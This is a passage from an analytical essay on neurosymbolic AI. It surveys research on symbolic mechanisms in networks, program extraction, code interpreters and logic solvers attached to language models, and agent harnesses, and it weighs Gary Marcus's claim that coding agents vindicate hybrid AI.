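Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns to find out when variables appear. They measured how often swapping the internal vector for A with the one for B produced the answer that the opposite rule would give. The swap almost never did so in networks trained on 200 examples and always did in those trained on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the networks answered correctly but the swap worked only 5% of the time, so they were solving the task another way. With ten rules, the swap worked 95% of the time.

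The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention passed the swap test in all five runs. In another experiment, each word appeared only as A or only as B during training, and the test reversed the roles. This is like having to understand that John loves Mary after hearing only about Mary loving people. Networks with small vocabularies failed, but those with large ones succeeded.

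These networks developed only the first of the three groups of heads. They did the rest of the task by rotating their internal vectors in a way that depended on the rule, which resembles the role-swapping weights in Smolensky's scheme. Taylor Webb worked on both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues are more pessimistic in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). They argue that systematic generalization rarely appears without extra structure or pressure in training, and that even abundant data won't produce it if important combinations are missing. This is compatible with Li and Webb's results, since both groups emphasize variety in the data. Belova and colleagues recommend writing down a field's concepts explicitly and using them to generate training examples for small specialized models. That would add logic through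 the data without changing the network's components.

Researchers can still explain very little of what a large model does. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Anthropic's researchers traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model identified Texas first, then Austin. But such tracing requires much manual labeling and works only for some prompts.

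### From a network to a short program

If a network has learned a readable algorithm, a program might be able to extract it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues tried this in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) with small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. Their system, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights and looks for a pattern in its internal states. It then finds formulas for how the states change and inserts them into a template program in Python.

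In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the output digit and the carry. The network had learned the addition method taught in school from examples, and MIPS could write it out as code.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which involved turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into another list. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. The 52% success rate somewhat overstates how well MIPS works, because Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly.

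The method would also be hard to scale up. No network in the search had an internal state of more than 128 numbers. When the states represent bits, MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

### Building the algorithm in

Knowledge of a learned circuit can guide the design of new networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used the clock circuit to choose constraints meant to let a network skip the memorization phase. But networks had already learned the circuit without such constraints, so on this task they can at most make learning faster or more reliable.

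Kim (2025), in *Standard Neural Computation Alone Is Insufficient for Logical Intelligence*, proposes to replace some ordinary neurons with logical ones. Their "and" is a smooth version of taking the smallest input:

soft-AND(z) = Σ wᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−βzᵢ) / Σ e^(−βzⱼ)

With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the result is their average, 0.55, when β is 0 and almost exactly 0.2 when β is 10. Gradient training can therefore adjust a unit that behaves nearly like strict logic. The task in Kim's test was to learn "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" from 20 examples. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1 that counted as true above 0.5, so much of the difficulty may have been finding that threshold. A lead of about four points on such a task is almost no evidence about large models.

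Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proposed a programming language called tensor logic in October 2025. It rests on a similarity between logical rules and the multiplications in a neural network. Suppose table S has a 1 wherever x is a sister of y, and table P has a 1 wherever y is a parent of z. The rule for aunts is then

Aunt[x, z] = H(Σ S[x, y] · P[y, z])

where the sum runs over every y, and H turns any positive number into 1. A network layer also adds up products, so the same notation can describe both. This is elegant, but a notation doesn't make a model more capable, and Domingos reported no benchmark results.

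In March 2026 the company Percepta described a transformer that runs computer programs. Its weights encode an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C code can be compiled into. The transformer writes out each step of the program, putting into practice the idea behind Merrill and Sabharwal's proof. A conventional processor can run the same programs far faster, so the interpreter's practical value would depend on combining it with a language model, which the demonstration did not do.

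Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University reported the strongest comparison in early 2026. Their system for a simulated robot arm uses a symbolic planner to decide which block to move next and a small learned controller to carry out the movement. They compared it with fine-tuned versions of π0, a general robot model that turns images and instructions directly into movements.

| System | Task | Baseline | Scale | Result |
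|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's logical neurons | A three-input logical formula | Ordinary neurons | About 100 weights | 84.7%, compared with 80.3% |
| Tensor logic | None | None | None | Worked examples only |
| Percepta's interpreter | Running programs, including a Sudoku solver | None | 7 layers | Millions of steps |
| Scheutz's planner and controller | Tower of Hanoi with three blocks | π0 | Small controller; π0 has about 3 billion weights | 95%, compared with 34% |
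| The same, without further training | Tower of Hanoi with four blocks | π0 | As above | 78%, compared with 0% |

The robot result shows a real advantage, and training the hybrid also took roughly a hundredth of the energy. But the Tower of Hanoi is close to an ideal case for a planner, because a short list of which block lies on which describes everything relevant to the puzzle.

These results have little independent confirmation. In January 2026, Swapn Shah and Wlodek Zadrozny implemented parts of tensor logic and used them to derive ancestors in a biblical family tree of nearly 2,000 people. Their work confirms that the notation works, but not that it improves on existing methods. No one is known to have independently repeated the other three results.

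### Readable parts for safety

Some researchers want readable components even if networks can manage without them. In 2023 Max Tegmark, who later worked on MIPS, and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence. In their plan, a network learns a task, AI tools extract what it learned as ordinary code, and a proof shows that the code meets requirements set by people. As with Lean, a simple program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it.

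David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in 2024 that combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. For an insulin pump, the world model might predict a patient's blood sugar and the specification might set a safe range. The verifier would have to prove that the pump's doses keep the predicted blood sugar within that range. The controller that chooses the doses could still be an unreadable network.

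A guarantee like this could be worth having even if it made the pump slightly worse, so the failed predictions about capability don't count against the argument. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a patient with a fever responds to insulin differently than the model predicts, the dose may be dangerous even though the proof is valid. Andrew Dickson made this objection more generally in 2024, arguing that the most worrying AI risks involve systems too complex to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. Broad requirements such as "do not harm anyone" are also hard to specify formally, unlike "keep blood sugar between these two values."

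Weaker assurances are more practical. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, describe layers that assign zero probability to any output that breaks a stated rule, which can force a language model to follow a required grammar. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, translate formulas of simple true-or-false logic into a small network, with a proof that its lowest-energy states are exactly the ones that satisfy the formulas. They propose attaching this network to larger ones to impose fairness or safety rules. Both methods work only for rules that can be stated formally.

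Scale is the other main objection. Chiatti and colleagues, who favor such methods, acknowledge that verifying a neural network often requires simplified assumptions or a great deal of computation. The modular addition network has roughly 230,000 weights and took considerable effort to understand. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, about three million times as many. Yang and colleagues studied a large model, but they explained how it handles one kind of pattern and did not replace any of it with code. No developer of a leading model has announced replacing part of a trained network with an extracted program, logical neurons or a built-in interpreter, though most publish too little about their designs to rule it out.

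## Interpreters, solvers and agent harnesses, and the dispute over who was right

The leading developers connect their networks to hand-written programs. A chatbot can run Python code, and a coding agent can search files, compile a program and test it. Marcus considers this proof that he was right. Whether he was right depends on what these programs contribute and what he predicted.

### Letting Python do the sums

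Developers call the ordinary software around a model its harness. It runs the programs that the model requests and returns their output as text.

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, tested a simple version in which the model writes one program and Python runs it at the end. One of their problems concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A correct program for the number of loaves left is

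```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

In the paper's illustration, Python gives the correct answer, 74, while a model reasoning in words subtracts the returned loaves and gets 62. An interpreter removes errors in carrying out the steps but not in choosing them, so Python would not have prevented this mistake. A program ending in "baked - sold - returned" also runs and gives 62.

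The gain on ordinary word problems was modest, because choosing the steps was already the harder part. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 65.6% right when it worked in words and 72.0% when it used Python. Taking the most common of 40 answers raised the scores to 78.0% and 80.4% and narrowed the gap. Gao and colleagues then made a harder set, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. The interpreter made a very large difference on this set. They compared 25 of the model's solutions in words to these harder problems with its solutions to the originals. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the model had mostly failed at the arithmetic.

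In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) ran the same two tests on GPT-4o, a later model. The two studies used different prompts, so the table is most useful for comparing the two methods within each model.

| Model and method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, in words | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| code-davinci-002, with Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |
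| GPT-4o, in words | 94.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o, with Python | 87.7% | 75.7% |

Python had become a disadvantage for GPT-4o on ordinary problems and helped only moderately with large numbers. Working in words, GPT-4o also did better on GSM-Hard than the older model did with an interpreter. An interpreter still does long multiplications more reliably and with less compute, but its benefit on GSM-Hard had shrunk from 38 points to less than 7.

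### From a puzzle to a solver

An interpreter carries out steps that the model has already put in order, while a solver takes only the conditions that the answer must meet and finds the answer itself. In 2023 two groups connected language models to solvers. In Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, the model translates a problem into one of several formal languages, each with its own solver. If the solver can't read the translation, it returns an error message and the model tries again. In LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, the model translates the premises and the proposed conclusion into first-order logic, and a theorem prover determines whether the conclusion follows. LINC repeats the translation several times and takes the most common result.

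A small puzzle used by He and Wang shows how this works. Arnold, Peter and Eric live in three houses in a row, numbered from left to right. Each has a different lunch (spaghetti, pizza or grilled cheese) and a different favorite color (yellow, white or red). In the translation, every name, lunch and color stands for a house number.

| Clue | Translation |
|---|---|
| The person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow | red − yellow = 1 or −1 |
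| The spaghetti eater likes yellow | spaghetti = yellow |
| The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red | pizza − red = 1 or −1 |
| Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater | Peter = spaghetti − 1 |
| Eric is the spaghetti eater | Eric = spaghetti |

The model also has to include constraints that no two people share a house, a lunch or a color. There are six ways to arrange each set, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements. The solver assigns one value at a time and backtracks as soon as a condition fails.

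A person can find the answer more directly. Eric, spaghetti and yellow belong to the same house. The red house is next to both that house and the pizza house, so it must be in the middle, with Eric at one end. Since Peter lives directly to Eric's left, Eric is in house 3, Peter in house 2 and Arnold in house 1.

If the model translates "directly to the left" as "somewhere to the left" (Peter < spaghetti), the puzzle has a second solution, with Peter in house 1 and Arnold in house 2. The program in He and Wang's example retrieves only one solution, so it could print the wrong one without warning. Retrieving all solutions would expose this mistake, because such a puzzle should have exactly one. But if the model reverses the direction and writes Peter = spaghetti + 1, there is exactly one solution, with Eric in house 1, Peter in house 2 and Arnold in house 3, so the answer is wrong even though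 the solver works correctly.

Translating a text into logic is harder when the text leaves things unsaid. On EntailmentBank, where the task is to show how a conclusion follows from facts in ordinary English, GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it reasoned in words and 27.4% when it had to write a logic program. He and Wang found that the programs often omitted rules that a reader takes for granted. Olausson's group had seen a milder version of this with LINC. GPT-4 scored 26 points higher with LINC than with chain of thought on artificially generated logic problems, but about the same with either method on problems in more natural English.

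### When a solver still helps

Solvers are most useful when the conditions are easy to state but there are many combinations to search. He and Wang tested this on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles like the one above, with up to six houses and six features. The largest have 720⁶, or about 140 quadrillion, possible arrangements. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles working in words and 71.7% when it wrote constraints for a Python solver. Even CodeLlama-13B, a small programming model, solved 35.2% with a solver.

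People still had to help with the translation. The 71.7% depended on one worked example that turned each sentence of a puzzle into one line of code. Without it, GPT-4o tended to write a procedure for solving the puzzle instead of a list of conditions, and it scored 38.1%. Even with the example, it solved only 12.5% of the largest puzzles, which have more clues to mistranslate and take longer to search.

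He and Wang present solvers as an alternative to reasoning models' long chains of thought, but neither model they tested is a reasoning model. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, who created ZebraLogic, had already tested reasoning models on its puzzles in early 2025. Without a solver, OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 78.7%, though both did much worse on the largest ones. Reinforcement learning had therefore closed the gap that a solver had closed for GPT-4o. A solver might well improve reasoning models too, especially on large puzzles, but He and Wang's results can't show by how much.

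Kambhampati, the Arizona State skeptic, argues that models should propose answers and other programs should check them. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans in standard planning tests could be carried out and reached the goal. They then used a conventional program to simulate each plan and gave the model the errors it found. Within 15 rounds, the model solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of package-delivery problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the blocks and actions with unrelated words, which left the logic unchanged, the same method solved only about 10%.

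Later that year, his group tested a preview of o1 without a checker. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only 23.6% of problems that required at least 20 moves. A classical planning program solved them all in a fraction of the time. Kambhampati's claim that models can't plan by themselves had become too strong for short problems. His case for outside checkers holds up better, because a checker with a correct description of the blocks and moves can identify the 2.2% of plans that are wrong, which the model doesn't do.

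*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that checks every step instead of the finished answer. The model states one conclusion at a time, such as that Alice has the cat, while a conventional program keeps a table of what is still possible. The program rejects a conclusion that contradicts the table, crosses off whatever an accepted one rules out, and fills in any entry with only one option left. In the full version, it also names an unsettled entry with the fewest options as a hint to the model. With this help, Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, solved 34 of 35 ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with none using ordinary chain of thought.

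The score of zero is hard to trust as a basis for comparison because it covers even puzzles with only two houses and three features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved all of those in words, according to He and Wang's figures. Sonnet is a stronger model than Haiku, but Usmanova and colleagues also acknowledge that their answer-reading software missed some of a Sonnet model's replies in another test. They left reasoning models to future work.

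Their ablation is more informative, though it used only six puzzles. Hints alone led to a correct solution in all 18 attempts, while checking alone did so in 72% of attempts. In this experiment, Haiku rarely contradicted itself but often got stuck, and hints about where to look next helped it most. The hints came from hand-written logic, so the result still supports pairing a model with a symbolic program, but not the usual explanation that the program is needed to catch the model's errors.

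### Marcus's claim of vindication

In July 2025, Marcus based his case mainly on interpreters. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* points out that OpenAI had let ChatGPT run Python since 2023 and that its reasoning model o3 could too. It also cites the launch of Grok 4, where xAI showed that the model did much better with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. xAI reported scores of about 25% without tools and 39% with them. The tools included web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts. Marcus also quoted Chollet, who considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

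In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus went further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, arguing that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He described a 3,167-line "kernel" with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, which he considered straight out of classical symbolic AI. Anthropic had written it this way, he argued, because a language model alone is too erratic when patterns have to be exactly right.

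This would vindicate Marcus only if the software around the model were symbolic AI of the kind he had called for, and were the reason the agent performed well. He offers no comparison of the same model with and without that software.

### Is a coding agent symbolic AI?

Counting branch points can't settle this, because a check for an expired login adds as much to the count as a rule of logic. In the symbolic AI of the 1980s, the rules contained knowledge of the subject. An expert system for diagnosing infections, for instance, had rules about bacteria. A coding agent's main loop has to work for accounting software as well as for games, so it can't contain the reason a particular program crashes. The model has to work that out and decide what to change.

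Marcus's own examples also show that ordinary software can't be enough to make a system neurosymbolic. In the 2025 essay, he counts GPT-2 as a pure language model, even though it ran inside a hand-written loop that added each new token to the text and ran the network again. If such a loop made a system neurosymbolic, GPT-2 would be neurosymbolic too, and he would have had no pure language model to criticize.

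D'Avila Garcez, writing without Lamb in December 2025, defines "neurosymbolic" more carefully. He counts a whole system as neurosymbolic when an agent's code runs and manipulates symbols, but he doesn't count a network as neurosymbolic just because it is written in Python or takes in and produces symbols. By this standard, Marcus is right about Claude Code, but because of the programs it runs, not its 486 branches.

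The tools are the stronger part of his argument. When a compiler checks whether a program uses numbers and text consistently, it applies strict rules of inference that people wrote and can read. A test suite does something similar to Kambhampati's checker, since its output shows the model that a proposed repair has failed. These programs take over work that the network would do less reliably. But human programmers had long used compilers and tests for the same reasons, and the tools were not written to supply a missing part of a neural network.

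### The harness or the model

Four comparisons change either the harness or the model and keep the other fixed. Three use either SWE-bench, in which an agent must repair real faults in open-source software, or METR's collection of tasks, which measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. The fourth uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

| What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
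|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, on 300 SWE-bench problems in 2024 | A plain command line, or special commands for viewing and editing files | 11%, or 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's tasks in early 2026 | METR's simple loop, or Claude Code | No clear difference |
| A harness of about 100 lines, on 500 SWE-bench problems | GPT-4o, or Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6%, or 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness, or one with OpenAI's context management | 62.7%, or 99.9% |

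METR's result is the most direct evidence on Marcus's claim because METR tested Claude Code, the product he was writing about. Claude Code did not clearly outperform a much simpler harness running the same model, nor did OpenAI's Codex clearly outperform one of METR's own harnesses. Commercial harnesses may have benefits that such a test misses, since they also have to be safe and pleasant to use. But if the elaborate symbolic code were the main reason for Claude Code's ability, removing most of it should have made a large difference.

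Comparing two models in the 100-line harness supports the same conclusion. Some of the test problems have probably leaked into training data, which would exaggerate the newer model's lead, but leakage is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 50 points. Both models had the same access to a command line, so the improvement came from the model. The newer model may have improved through training with tools, in which test results supply the reward. Symbolic programs would then have contributed during training, rather than through the branches in the harness's code.

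None of these comparisons removes the harness entirely. Without one, a model can't open a file or run a test, so it would fail almost every task of this kind. Marcus would therefore be right to say that a coding agent needs ordinary software, but that doesn't show that the software explains why agents became so much better.

The ARC-AGI-3 result shows that a harness can greatly affect even a strong model's score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses Astra's 62.7% to compare it with other models, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July 2026. The foundation measured Astra's 99.9% on the same day, using a harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI. A long game produces more text than a model can use well at once, and context management determines which parts the model can still see.

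Both harnesses are hand-written software, so the 37-point difference between them doesn't compare a network with symbols to one without, and doesn't measure the value of logic. Keeping a better record of earlier moves gives the model more to reason with, but doesn't supply the rules of the game or draw conclusions from the record. The result would support the case for explicit logic if the second harness contained a solver that worked out the games, but nothing in ARC Prize's description of it as context management suggests that it did. The result also doesn't show that Astra reasons without symbols internally, which only an analysis of its weights and activity could establish.

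### What Marcus had predicted

Marcus says his 2001 book called for three things that networks lacked: operations on variables, structured representations in which "horse rides astronaut" differs from "astronaut rides horse", and a database-like way to keep records of individuals separate from general knowledge of their kinds. These were claims about how a mind represents the world. An interpreter has variables and a database can keep records, but a language model that uses them doesn't necessarily represent anything differently inside. If training has produced variables inside the network, as some experiments suggest, that would fit the book better than Claude Code does.

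In 2018 Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and proposed integrating it, as a system good at perception, with symbolic systems, which are good at inference and abstraction. Connecting a network to Python fits that general proposal, but a coding agent largely reverses the division of labor he described, because the network draws most of the inferences and the symbolic programs carry out its instructions. For example, when a model writes a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the network supplies the method and the interpreter executes the moves reliably.

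Marcus's 2020 article, "The Next Decade in AI", treated a hybrid system as the first of four steps, along with stores of knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He claims only that the first step has happened and expects the other three to follow. This claim is more modest than his headline suggests, and it is true if "hybrid" is defined broadly.

Critics complain that the claim has weakened over time, from a risky prediction that intelligence needs built-in rules and structured knowledge to an almost certain one that AI products will contain ordinary software. Marcus's statements give this complaint some support. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that connecting interpreters to language models was probably not enough, that leaving such models at the core might be a mistake, and that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on more complex tasks that require reasoning. Nine months later, he called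 a code agent with a language model at its core the biggest advance since the language model.

Marcus replies that his opponents have changed their position more than he has. He reports that Hinton compared belief in symbols to belief in the ether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. In 2018, according to Marcus, Hinton also likened hybrid systems to adding electricity to a gasoline engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". If Hinton meant that the best systems would have no use for symbolic programs, he was wrong. Marcus had consistently said that he wanted both deep learning and symbols, and people who say he wanted to abandon deep learning misrepresent him.

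But Hinton's remark was about putting programs inside the network, and an interpreter stays outside it. Marcus says that developers build in the ability to use Python instead of having the model learn it. Developers do build the connection to Python, but the model has to learn when to use it and what code to write. Marcus also suggests that everyone hid the symbolic part, but in 2022 Gao and colleagues openly described their system as a combination of a neural model and a symbolic interpreter. The outcome therefore shows that rejecting every kind of hybrid was wrong, but it only weakly supports the claim that people must supply the logic.

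### Other views of what symbols are for

Belle and Marcus defend a stronger claim than the essay on Claude Code. They argue that a logical solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable" because logical reasoning must still work when names and symbols change. The failure of planning models on renamed blocks supports their concern, but o1's results on ZebraLogic and the olympiad proofs in ordinary prose count against their conclusion. They also say that models don't reliably understand how to use tools. Their evidence is a 2023 article by Marcus and Ernest Davis, which covers much older models than the coding agents Marcus praised a few weeks after his paper with Belle came out.

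D'Avila Garcez wants a closer connection than either tools or harnesses provide. He proposes a cycle in which researchers extract symbolic rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, and train the network on the result. He concedes that extracting rules is the main bottleneck and may be impossible for a whole large language model, so he suggests starting with small parts of a network. By his account, the leaders of the AI industry had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as a mainstream approach by the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's announcement five months earlier that they had accidentally vindicated it. D'Avila Garcez is also concerned about today's agents because they run code without a formal account of what it should do.

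Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects symbols to become less important in how AI systems reason and more important in how people control them. He argues that explicit reasoning makes up for information that a simplified model of the world leaves out, so richer models need less explicit reasoning. Human drivers rely on a traffic light because they cannot track every car at a crossing. Self-driving cars that share detailed information might not need the light, but pedestrians would still need it to know what the cars will do. Similarly, Sun expects people to need specifications, rules and proofs to control AI systems that do not reason with them.

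Sun offers no experiments. The word problems fit his prediction, since Python's advantage shrank or disappeared with a better model. The house puzzles fit it less well. Their clues contain all the relevant information, and GPT-4o could often translate all of them correctly, but it still needed a solver to search through the combinations. Explicit reasoning can therefore help when an answer takes many steps to find, even if the model has all the information.
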